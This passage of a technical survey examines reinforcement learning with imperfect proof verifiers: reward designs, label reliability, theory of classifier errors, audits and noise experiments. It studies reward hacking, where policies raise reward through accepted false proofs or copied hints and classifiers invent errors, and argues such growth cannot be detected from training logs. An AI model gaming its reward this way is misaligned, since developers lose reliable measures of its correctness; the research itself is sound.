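where the sum is the total length of all *N* checks. The first term is the GRPO rule and the second is the DAPO rule. A value of η = 0.6 kept the length stable for all three sizes of classifier, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

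Take a group with one check of 1,000 tokens and another of 4,000.

| Rule | Total weight of the short check | Total weight of the long check |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (η = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DAPO (η = 0) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Mixed (η = 0.6) | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Each token of the short check still has about two and a half times the weight of a token in the long one, compared with four times under GRPO. The formula affects only the length of the checks, and a correct guess still receives the same reward as a well-reasoned verdict.

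### Grading the criticisms

DeepSeek addressed the weakness by grading what the classifier writes about a proof. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that lists the problems in a proof and then gives it a score *s′*, where 1 means complete and rigorous, 0.5 means minor errors or omissions, and 0 means a fatal flaw. A DeepSeek model wrote the training proofs for problems from a pool of 17,503 contest problems, and mathematicians gave a sample of these proofs their true scores *s*.

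In the first version, the reward was the product of *R*_score = 1 − |*s′* − *s*| and a format reward, which was zero if the output lacked the required phrases or a score. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it relies on a false lemma. A classifier that missed the false lemma, wrongly criticized a sound step and still gave the proof 0 would earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues call this a critical vulnerability because the classifier could learn to report errors that don't exist.

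They therefore trained a meta-verifier, a model that reads the problem, the proof and the check, and judges whether the reported errors are real and justify the score. Mathematicians graded a set of checks as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict these grades. The classifier's reward then became

*R*_V = *R*_format × *R*_score × *R*_meta

where *R*_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms are multiplied, a correct score with an invented criticism earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives the check a 0, and a partly justified check can earn at most 0.5.

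On held-out proofs, the average quality of the checks rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier measured this quality, so some of the gain may come from checks that it rates higher but that are no better. Because the scores were no more accurate, meta-verification has limited benefit for a policy whose reward is just the score. Better checks are more useful when a model has to repair a proof, or when developers use them to label new proofs, as DeepSeek later did.

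*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a similar reward for a 35-billion-parameter classifier. A meta-verifier grades each check by how well it agrees with an expert's assessment, so that the classifier does more than predict whether the proof is correct.

The Chinese company MiniMax compares the reported errors with a list of known ones. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes the Verifier Expert, a classifier with four verdicts: no errors, minor gaps, has errors, and fundamentally wrong. MiniMax decided against training on verdicts alone because the classifier might learn to predict them from surface patterns without really reading the proof. The reward is instead

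*R* = 0.7 × *R*_error + 0.3 × *R*_verdict

where *R*_error measures how well the reported errors match the known ones in meaning. A check with the right verdict and entirely wrong criticisms earns at most 0.3. Since the training data contain equal numbers of all four verdicts, a random guess with worthless criticisms would average only 0.075.

The sum is more lenient than DeepSeek's product, because a check that finds every known error but picks the wrong verdict still earns 0.7. The main weakness of MiniMax's reward is that it gives no credit for finding a real error missing from the list, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier could recognise that error. However, DeepSeek's approach depends on a model's mathematical judgment for every check, although Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one.

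### Step labels from Lean

A formal proof program can show where an argument fails without relying on a model's judgment of the mathematics. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used one such program, Lean, to label each step of natural-language proofs. For each of about 17,800 theorem statements already written in Lean, a language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, wrote a proof in ordinary sentences, each paired with a line of Lean code expressing the same step. The purpose was to collect genuine mistakes, so the model never saw Lean's response, which might have led it to repair them or give up.

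Lean then checked the code. If it all compiled and a second model confirmed that the sentences matched, every step was labelled correct. Otherwise, the steps before the failure were labelled correct, and the failing step and all later steps were labelled incorrect. The second model also judged whether the failure was a mathematical error or a coding error. It could try once to repair a coding error. After filtering, the collection has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps. Lean is used only to produce the training data, and the classifier takes only the sentences as input.

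The classifier labels every step and gives an overall verdict. Let *R*_c be the share of correct steps that it labels correct, and *R*_i the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Its reward is

*r* = 0.7 × *R*_step + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

For a proof with an error, *R*_step is *R*_c × *R*_i. Either share counts as 1 if the proof has no steps of that kind. For a correct proof, *R*_step is 1 if the classifier accepts every step and 0 otherwise. The whole reward is zero if the output has no reasoning or if its verdict contradicts its step labels.

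Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues illustrate the formula with a six-step algebra proof. Step 5 claims without justification that conjugation by *y*, an operation from group theory, leaves *x* unchanged, so steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. In their example, the classifier marks only step 6 as incorrect. It accepts all four correct steps (*R*_c = 1) and catches one of the two incorrect ones (*R*_i = 0.5), so *R*_step = 0.5. The verdict is right, so the reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65.

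The classifier is instructed to mark every step after the first error as incorrect, so it only has to choose where to place that error. The same formula gives the reward for every possible answer.

| First step marked incorrect | *R*_c | *R*_i | Verdict on the proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Right | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | Right | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | Right | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1 | Right | 0.825 |
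| 5 | 1 | 1 | Right | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.5 | Right | 0.65 |
| None | 1 | 0 | Wrong | 0 |

A classifier that rejected this proof and picked the step with the first error at random would still average 0.65. The reward therefore favours the right step but still gives some credit for a lucky verdict. It doesn't depend on what is wrong at that step, so the classifier could mark step 5 for an invented reason and earn the full 1.00.

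A classifier may reject an incorrect proof in fluent language and give the right verdict or score, but justify it with an error that doesn't exist. The four systems treat such a check very differently.

| System | Reward for the check |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1 |
| Shao and colleagues | 0 if the meta-verifier gives the check a 0 |
| MiniMax | At most 0.3 if no reported error matches a known one |
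| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | Between 0.3 and 1, depending on the marked steps |

DeepSeek's reward is the strictest here if the meta-verifier is accurate. LeanPRM's is more lenient but doesn't require a model to grade the checks during training.

### How reliable the labels are

Expert labels are the usual standard, but even DeepSeek stopped relying on them as its policy improved and the errors in its proofs became harder to find. In the last two rounds of training, an automated process produced the labels. The classifier checked each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviewed every check that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier upheld enough of the checks that gave a proof its lowest score, the proof received that score. If it upheld none of the reported problems, the proof was labelled fully correct. The remaining proofs went to experts or were discarded.

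This process should work well when the classifier finds an error in some checks but not in others. But if the classifier misses the error in a false proof every time, the proof gets a score of 1, and training on that label teaches the classifier to rate the proof as correct. Shao and colleagues report that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure.

MiniMax also took its labels from models. While training its policy, it had several models judge each proof and kept the harshest result. The Verifier Expert was trained on those verdicts and error reports. Like taking the minimum of three checks in the earlier example, this method accepts fewer false proofs but rejects more sound ones, because a single mistaken objection is enough to reject a proof. The Verifier Expert would then learn to treat such objections as real errors.

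Lean has a similar bias towards rejection. It almost never accepts an invalid formal argument, but it rejects a sound step if the code for that step is wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give the example of a proof that 2^*d* − 1 divides 2^*n* − 1 whenever *d* divides *n*. The third step uses a true and relevant fact about differences of powers, but the code referred to it in a form that the version of Lean's library in use did not accept. The step failed and was labelled incorrect, along with the rest of a correct proof.

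To measure the problem, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave 100 proofs from the unfiltered collection to Claude Opus 5, without showing it the labels. It returned 99 usable answers. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. If it was right about those 20, 43% of the proofs labelled incorrect were sound. It may have missed some errors, though, and no human experts reviewed its answers.

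They also had the model judge individual steps that Lean had rejected, 30 from each of six classes of error.

| Class of error | Type | Steps judged sound, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewrite direction | Formal | 28 |
| Theorem misapplication | Formal | 26 |
| Other | Formal | 26 |
| Automation misuse | Formal | 23 |
| Unjustified assumption | Mathematical | 13 |
| Invalid inequality bound | Mathematical | 13 |

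Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed every proof whose first error was in a formal class, more than a third of the incorrect ones. This removed the worst labels, but the two mathematical classes remained, and the judge considered 13 of 30 steps in each to be sound. The researchers think most of these were correct steps with faulty code, which the second model had mistaken for mathematical errors. An "incorrect" label is therefore much less reliable than a "correct" one, even after filtering.

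Some of the disagreement may come from different standards. LeanPRM treats a true statement as an error if the proof doesn't justify it adequately, and graders disagree about how much detail is enough. A classifier trained on these labels may learn to reject short but valid proofs.

Labelling sound proofs as incorrect also worsens the problem of right verdicts for wrong reasons. The classifier can match such a label only by objecting to something that is fine, so a verdict-only reward teaches it to invent errors. DeepSeek's formula offers some protection, because a check with an invented objection earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives it a 0. However, a check that accepts the proof also earns nothing if the label is 0. LeanPRM has no such safeguard, and the classifier earns the full reward for objecting to the step that Lean wrongly rejected.

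Even with accurate labels, a classifier can learn a shortcut if something other than a proof's correctness predicts its label. In LeanPRM, 94% of the proofs from Lean-Workbook are correct, but only 25% of those from NuminaMath, which supplied harder problems. A classifier could label 84% of these proofs correctly just by recognising their source. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed this shortcut by repeating the rarer kind of proof from each source until correct and incorrect proofs were equally common. But only 284 of the Lean-Workbook proofs are incorrect, so each had to appear about 17 times, and the classifier could partly memorise them.

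The wording of a proof can also reveal its label. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues discarded incorrect proofs whose failing step contained phrases such as "does not follow". A list of phrases easily misses other wordings, and one of their published examples still describes its failing step as the weak point of the argument. A classifier that learned to detect such admissions would do well on this data, but a policy trained on its outputs could earn more reward just by leaving them out.

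## Theory: what classification errors do to the policy's learning

Whether a classifier with known error rates can still teach the policy mathematics depends mainly on whether its errors are random. If they are, so that every false proof has the same chance of acceptance, theory predicts that training slows down but still works. If the classifier reliably accepts particular kinds of false proof, training can raise the reward while the policy gets worse.

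### Random errors shrink the signal

Let FPR be the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, and assume that errors depend only on whether a solution is correct. If a fraction *c* of the policy's solutions to a problem are correct, the expected reward is

*c*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *c*)FPR = FPR + *J* × *c*, where *J* = 1 − FPR − FNR.

This *J* is Youden's J, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses at random.

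The constant term FPR has no effect on a group-relative algorithm, because it raises every solution's expected reward and the group average by the same amount. With a false positive rate of 10%, a false negative rate of 20% and a policy that is right a quarter of the time, the average reward is 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.275.

| Solution | Expected reward | Minus the average | Same, with a perfect classifier |
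|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | +0.525 | +0.75 |
| Incorrect | 0.10 | −0.175 | −0.25 |

Both values in the third column are 0.7 times those in the last. On average, the policy moves in the same direction as it would with a perfect classifier, but only *J* times as far.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out where many such updates lead. In the simplest version of their model, the policy gives either a correct or an incorrect solution, and *c* changes at the rate

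η × (*J*/σ) × *c*²(1 − *c*)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* alone decides the direction. If *J* is positive, *c* rises towards 1, however noisy the classifier is. If *J* is zero, there is no systematic change, only random drift from sampling. If *J* is negative, the classifier accepts incorrect solutions more often than correct ones, and *c* falls towards 0.

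Rad and colleagues summarise this by saying that noise changes the speed of learning but not its eventual outcome. They estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps when *J* is 0.5. In practice, *J* can be close to zero. The language-model verifier whose errors Cai and colleagues counted had a balanced accuracy of at most about 52%, so its *J* was at most about 0.04.

In the model, a policy that never solves a problem stays at *c* = 0, because training has no correct solution to make more likely. Late in training, doubling the number of updates halves the remaining share of incorrect solutions if the classifier sometimes rejects correct ones, and cuts it to a quarter if the classifier never does.

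### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

The σ in the formula comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Because of this division, a policy can learn at different speeds from two classifiers with the same *J*. On a hard problem, a perfect classifier accepts very few solutions, so σ is small and dividing by it greatly enlarges the signal. False positives add variation unrelated to correctness, which increases σ and weakens the signal. False negatives don't have this effect on hard problems, because there are few correct solutions to reject.

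The next table shows how fast the policy learns, relative to its speed with a perfect classifier, when 2% of solutions are correct. The first result follows from Rad and colleagues' formula, which takes σ over all the solutions the policy might write. The second applies the same reasoning to the average advantages in groups of eight solutions.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | *J* | Speed by the formula | Speed with groups of eight |
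|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.7 | 83% | 71% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 31% | 62% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.7 | 21% | 53% |

The differences are much smaller in groups of eight, because no advantage in such a group can exceed 2.65, but the order is the same. At equal *J*, false positives slow learning more than false negatives do on problems that the policy rarely solves, and by symmetry the reverse holds on problems that it nearly always solves. Dr. GRPO, by contrast, doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it learns at *J* times the normal speed however often the policy solves a problem.

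### The same J with different base rates

Precision falls as the share of correct solutions falls, so it can be very low on hard problems even when *J* is high. *J* doesn't depend on that share, so a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20% always give a *J* of 0.7.

| Correct, of 100 proofs | Correct and accepted | Incorrect and accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 5 | 89% |
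| 25 | 20 | 7.5 | 73% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 14% |

In the last row, six out of seven rewards go to false proofs. If the policy writes proofs in groups of eight, the classifier accepts at least one correct proof in only 12% of groups. In 50% of groups, it accepts at least one false proof and no correct one. Rad and colleagues' model still predicts that the policy will eventually solve the problem every time. The false rewards cancel out because they go to a different false proof each time, so they don't reinforce any particular mistake. In the fuller version of their model, which has many kinds of solution, the remaining errors spread evenly over all the kinds of wrong solution.

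A real classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent across checks, because it tends to miss the same false lemma every time. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight solutions to the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of it.

Suppose instead that every proof has a fixed verdict, and that training raises the probability of all accepted proofs by the same factor until the policy writes nothing else. The relative frequencies of accepted proofs never change, so the policy's final accuracy equals the classifier's precision at the start of training. Classification errors would then affect the policy's final accuracy as well as how fast it learns. In the last row, accuracy would rise from 2% to 14% and stop there, whereas the random-error model predicts 100%.

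Evidence from programming falls between the two predictions. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training runs on test suites that accepted some faulty programs without anyone adding errors. *J* was positive, and the share of accepted errors did not grow in any of the three model families, as Rad and colleagues predict. But it declined in only one family and stayed flat in the other two, even in a continuation to twice the original length. A fixed test suite gives a program the same result every time, so a flat share is unsurprising, although the runs may have been too short or too few to detect a slow decline.

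### When accepted errors take over

Accuracy can also fall if training favours accepted errors over correct solutions. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analysed when this happens in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They divide solutions into correct solutions, accepted errors and rejected errors. They assume that the classifier accepts every correct solution, so the accepted solutions are the first two groups. If *a* is the share of solutions that the classifier accepts, and *q* is the share of accepted solutions that are errors, then the policy's accuracy is *a*(1 − *q*).

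The reward depends only on *a*. A developer who watches the reward in the following example would see it double.

| | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted solutions (*a*) | 30% | 60% |
| Errors among the accepted (*q*) | 10% | 60% |
| Correct solutions | 27% | 24% |
| Accepted errors, of all solutions | 3% | 36% |
| False positive rate | 4% | 47% |
| *J* | 0.96 | 0.53 |

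The classifier has not changed, but its false positive rate is much higher because the policy now writes more of the false proofs that the classifier has always accepted. *J* is positive throughout, yet correctness falls. Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to change during training, but their equation would still predict improvement at every moment because it assumes that the classifier is equally likely to accept any incorrect solution.

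Moya and colleagues show that correctness falls whenever

*a* × (rate of increase of *q*) > (1 − *q*) × (rate of increase of *a*).

The left side is the policy's loss from a rising share of errors among accepted solutions, and the right side is its gain from having more solutions accepted. Correctness can therefore keep improving for some time while that share rises.

Whether *q* grows depends on how the three groups are related in the policy's parameters. Let *s*_C be the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of correct solutions, and let *s*_E and *s*_R be the same for accepted errors and rejected solutions. All three groups must have some probability. The share of accepted errors then grows if and only if

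(*s*_E − *s*_C) · (*s*_C − *s*_R) + *q*‖*s*_E − *s*_C‖² > 0.

The first term, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, compares two changes to the policy: one that favours correct solutions over rejected ones, and one that favours accepted errors over correct solutions. The term is positive if the two changes point in broadly the same direction. Suppose the rejected proofs are disorganised, the correct ones are well organised, and the accepted errors are even better organised but rest on a false lemma. Learning to favour the correct proofs over the rejected ones then also moves the policy towards the accepted errors. The term is negative if the accepted errors have more in common with the rejected proofs, for example if both skip cases.

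The second term, called hack bias, is never negative. Accepted errors also earn rewards, so they pull the policy towards themselves in proportion to their share *q*. If the directions stay the same, a larger share strengthens the pull, which creates a feedback loop. But the directions change during training, so growth at one moment doesn't guarantee later growth.

Moya and colleagues tested the condition on an artificial problem with eight prompts, 48 possible responses to each, and a policy with four parameters. They could calculate both terms exactly and set the terms' starting values. The classifier accepted two-thirds of the responses at the start.

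| Errors among accepted responses at the start | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rose |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | Fell |
| 30% | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Rose |
| 30% | +1 | 1.2 | +2.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |

The three rows with 30% have the same classifier, precision and initial accuracy. They differ only in the features of the rejected responses, which determined whether correctness kept rising. No error rate measured in advance would distinguish them. In a language model with billions of parameters, nobody can calculate the two terms without knowing which accepted solutions are wrong, so the condition explains how accepted errors grow but cannot be used to predict their growth.

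### Why training records cannot reveal the problem

Moya and colleagues prove that, without further information about correctness, no method can reliably detect the growth of accepted errors from the training logs. This holds even if the logs contain every problem, solution and verdict, as well as the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

The proof compares two possible worlds in which the classifier gives the same verdicts. Every accepted solution is correct in the first world, while some are wrong in the second. If training starts from the same policy with the same random numbers, the policy generates the same first solutions, receives the same rewards and makes the same update in both worlds. The same then holds for every later step. The two training logs therefore match exactly, so any alarm based on them goes off equally often in both worlds, which means its detection rate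 equals its false alarm rate.

Knowing that some accepted solutions are wrong isn't enough to identify them from the log. If the correct and incorrect labels of all accepted solutions were swapped, the log would be the same, but any guess about a particular accepted solution would go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. No training adjustment that uses only the log can therefore be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without reducing correct solutions. If an adjustment did so under the original labels, it would reduce correct solutions without reducing accepted errors under the swapped ones.

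This also applies to the KL penalty. Moya and colleagues show that the probability of accepted errors can change by at most √(*K*/2), where *K* is the KL divergence from the starting policy. A penalty with weight β keeps *K* below (1 − *a*)/β, with *a* measured at the start. If *a* is 30% and β is 0.01, *K* could reach 70. The bound exceeds 100% once *K* is above 2, so it guarantees nothing at this setting.

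The theorem covers a worst case in which nothing is known about how a solution's text relates to its correctness. It doesn't apply when a mathematician or a different model can recognise a false lemma, because that provides information that isn't in the log. In practice, a developer needs an oracle, a trusted judgement of correctness from outside the training loop, on at least some of the accepted proofs.

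### Correcting the policy with audits

Moya and colleagues then show how to use such judgements during training. An audit determines whether an accepted solution is correct. The obvious correction is to add a step to each update that makes the audited errors less likely, but this step can also make correct solutions less likely, because they share the policy's parameters with the accepted errors.

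They avoid this by removing the part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient, the direction in which acceptance rises fastest. The rest has no immediate effect on total acceptance. Every accepted solution is either correct or an error, so any probability the correction takes from errors must go to correct solutions. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the rewards, accepted errors become rarer and correct solutions more common. If it stays strong enough throughout training, the share of errors also stays below a bound that falls as the correction gets stronger.

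Auditing a random sample of accepted solutions is enough. If each solution has a 25% chance of being audited, the algorithm can count each detected error four times, and the correction will be right on average. Less frequent audits require larger weights, which makes the correction noisier.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small open language model, using a task that required replacing digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned a reward for a wrong answer. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that the verifier accepted, and 40% responses that it rejected, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO.

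| Training | Correct on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| With audits of every accepted response | 97.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of them | 95.2% |

Under GRPO alone, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses on the test prompts. The experiment shows that the correction works with sampled gradients and a standard optimizer, which the theory doesn't cover. But it was an easy case for audits because there was only one known trick, the model had learned it before GRPO began, and the audits were always right.

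Auditing proofs takes much more work. If the classifier accepted 10,000 proofs during a run, auditing a quarter of them would require 2,500 expert judgements, each taking hours by the earlier estimate for an olympiad problem. A language model could do the audits more cheaply, but if it missed the same false lemmas as the classifier, its labels would add no information about the errors that matter most.

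The theory makes three main assumptions: the classifier and the set of problems stay fixed, the classifier never rejects a correct solution, and the policy follows the exact gradient in continuous time, without sampling noise, clipping or an adaptive optimizer. The second assumption is the least realistic for proofs. If the classifier rejects some valid proofs, training can make those proofs rarer, and total correctness can fall even while accepted errors decline. The growth condition then applies only to correct solutions that the classifier accepts. The limits on detection don't depend on this assumption, because allowing false negatives only adds possible worlds to tell apart.

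### Correcting for known error rates

Audits identify individual errors. A cheaper approach uses only the classifier's error rates, and Cai and colleagues propose two versions. The backward correction replaces the verdict *r*, which is 1 or 0, with

(*r* − FPR)/*J*.

With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, *J* is 0.7, so the corrected reward is 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 for an accepted solution and −0.1/0.7 = −0.14 for a rejected one. A correct solution then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and an incorrect one averages 0, as with a perfect classifier. The correction requires knowing both error rates, and dividing by *J* magnifies the noise when *J* is small.

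The forward correction requires only the false negative rate (FNR). It multiplies the update for each accepted solution by FNR and for each rejected one by FNR − 1, here +0.2 and −0.8. The average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct solutions and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −*J*, for incorrect ones. On average, the policy learns by moving away from incorrect solutions, which is equivalent to moving towards correct ones because the probabilities sum to 1.

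To estimate the false negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues sent a random tenth of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected to TinyV, a small language-model verifier. They counted the rejections TinyV overturned and scaled that count up to cover all the rejected answers. The method assumes that every answer the checker accepts is correct, which is nearly true for rule-based checkers but not for proof classifiers. The table gives the average accuracy of four policies on six sets of mathematics problems.

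| Policy | Before training | Rule-based rewards | Rules plus TinyV rechecks | Rechecks plus forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction beat plain rule-based rewards by 1.4 to 2.4 points. But when the policies got eight attempts per problem, two of the four did slightly better with the plain rules.

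These gains probably don't come from removing bias. The derivation at the start of this section shows that random errors don't change the average direction of the update, so there is no wrong direction to correct. Both corrections only shift and rescale the verdict, which GRPO's standardisation would undo, so Cai and colleagues don't standardise the corrected values within each group. Their uncorrected runs, however, used ordinary GRPO. Skipping standardisation is itself a substantial change. If the checker rejects all eight solutions in a group, the policy learns nothing from them under ordinary GRPO, but the forward correction makes all eight less likely. A comparison with an uncorrected run that also skipped standardisation would show how much the error rates themselves contribute.

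El Mansouri and colleagues' noise-corrected version of GRPO relies on the same factor *J*. It takes its error rates from the artificial mistakes described earlier, so if those mistakes understate the false positive rate, the correction is wrong even for random errors. Gupta and Joshi add that these runs had no clipping, and that restoring it improved the uncorrected baseline by about six points in a short test, so part of the damage attributed to noise may have come from the training setup.

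Neither correction works when the classifier's errors depend on which mistakes the policy makes. Suppose the overall error rates are still 10% and 20%, but the false positives all come from one false lemma that the classifier always accepts. With the backward correction, a proof using that lemma always gets a reward of 1.29, while correct proofs average only 1 because the classifier rejects a fifth of them. With the forward correction, the rewards are +0.2 for the false lemma and an average of 0 for correct proofs. Both corrections therefore reward using the lemma more than proving the theorem. Without any correction, the rewards would be 1 and 0.8, so the backward correction widens the gap from 0.2 to 0.29.

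Cai and colleagues derive the general form of this failure. The average update contains an extra term, the covariance between the verifier's verdict and the direction of the update among solutions that are equally correct. This term is zero if errors are random. If a phrase makes the verifier more likely to accept false proofs, the term pushes the policy towards using that phrase. Subtracting a constant or dividing by *J* cannot remove the term, so they recommend combining the correction with a more robust verifier.

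Both corrections still helped when the artificial errors depended on an answer's format, with average accuracies of 31.2% and 31.9% compared with 17.6% for the uncorrected run. But only the false negative rate varied with format. The false positive rate was 20% for every format, so the policy could not get more wrong answers accepted by changing format. The argument that the corrections fail when the policy can exploit false positives is sound in theory, but these experiments did not test it.

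### The limit at the strictest thresholds

A developer with a discriminative classifier could instead raise the threshold until false proofs rarely pass. How well this works depends on the classifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of correct solutions accepted against the share of incorrect ones accepted at every threshold. *J* is the curve's height above the diagonal for random guessing. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the highest accuracy attainable with an imperfect verifier depends on a different feature, the curve's shape near zero false positives.

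The reason follows from the definition of precision. Among accepted solutions, the ratio of correct to incorrect is

*c*/(1 − *c*) × (1 − FNR)/FPR.

The first factor depends on the policy and the second on the classifier. As the threshold rises, the second factor approaches the slope of the ROC curve at its starting point, where both shares are zero. If the slope is finite, precision has a ceiling below 100%. The earlier example of a classifier with four thresholds shows how differently *J* and precision behave.

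| Threshold | *J* | (1 − FNR)/FPR | Precision if 2% of proofs are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 2.4 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 4.5 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 14 | 22% |
| 0.95 | 0.39 | 32 | 40% |

The threshold with the lowest *J* has the highest precision. If the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate never exceeded 32, no threshold could give a precision above 40% on problems that the policy solves 2% of the time. Reaching 90% would require a ratio of 441, which the classifier could achieve by, for example, accepting about 44% of correct proofs and 0.1% of incorrect ones.

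This ceiling applies to choosing among solutions from a fixed policy, as in best-of-N selection. It also applies to training if the policy only learns to produce more of the solutions the classifier already accepts, in the same proportions. A policy that learns something general from correct proofs could exceed the ceiling, and one that learns a trick that fools the classifier could end up far below it.

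The ceiling is also hard to measure. Gupta and Joshi report that it cannot be predicted from measurements made with little computation. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would accept, on average, only one of the 1,000 incorrect proofs in a test set. The part of the curve that sets the ceiling is therefore estimated from the fewest examples. A policy in training may write far more than 1,000 incorrect proofs, and rewarding the ones the classifier accepts makes them more common.

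## Experiments in which the errors were put in on purpose

Researchers can test these predictions on tasks where a program can reliably check whether a solution is correct. The experimenter changes some of the program's verdicts before they reach the training algorithm, then uses unaltered verdicts to measure the trained policy's performance. Comparing this run with a second one that has the same settings but no changed verdicts shows how much the errors lowered performance. Reliable verdicts on natural-language proofs are too expensive for this, so the experiments use final-answer mathematics, programming exercises and similar tasks.

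### Random errors

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with an answer checker. For each question, they inverted all the rewards with a fixed probability, so that wrong answers to an affected question earned 1 and correct answers earned 0. The policy started at about 5% on MATH-500 and peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards. With 40% of questions inverted, it peaked at 72.02%, although *J* was only 0.2. At 50%, where *J* is zero, training failed, as the theory predicts.

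Llama-3.1-8B's results don't fit the theory. With 30% of questions inverted, *J* was 0.4, so training should only have been slower, but the model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning. Tolerance to noise also depended on the model in other experiments. Gupta and Joshi report that random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in El Mansouri and colleagues' runs.

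The Qwen result is also a poor test of how accurate verdicts need to be, because the policy improved almost as much when the reward ignored correctness. In that run, Lv and colleagues gave the policy a fortieth of a point for each of 40 stock phrases, such as "let me check". Accuracy rose from 5% to a peak of 70.21%, only two points below the peak of the run with 40% of questions inverted. It then declined because the policy kept re-examining its answers until it ran out of space.

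Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from entirely random rewards and 29.1 from true ones. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One disputed explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test during earlier training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. This matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

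### Flipping groups or single solutions

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compared several ways of distributing the same number of errors. The policies wrote short Python programs, and the reward was the share of three unit tests a program passed. The table shows the average true reward on 90 validation problems at the end of training.

| What was flipped, at a rate of 10% | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
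|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a group of solutions | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for a group of solutions | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for a single solution | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test's result for a single solution | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flipping a whole group did the least harm. Most of the other rows with errors come from only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but GRPO's formula gives a reason to expect this pattern. If two of eight solutions are correct, flipping the group changes their advantages from +1.73 to −1.73 and the others from −0.58 to +0.58. With 10% of groups flipped, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times its normal value. If all eight solutions are wrong, flipping the group gives them all a reward of 1, so their advantages are still zero. Flipping each solution separately with a 10% chance would reward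 at least one wrong solution in 57% of such groups.

Lv and colleagues had claimed that flipping single outputs would slow training but have little effect on the final result. They trained with PPO, which doesn't standardise rewards within a group, so the claim may be truer in their setup than in GRPO.

A proof classifier judges each proof separately, so its errors are more like flips of single solutions than flips of whole groups. To flip a whole group, it would have to accept every false proof of a theorem and reject every sound one. The high tolerance that Plesner and colleagues report applies to group flips. With up to 20% of groups flipped, Qwen3 8B stayed within one point of the clean result, and with 30% it lost about two points. These figures are uncertain, as the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

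### Which error costs more

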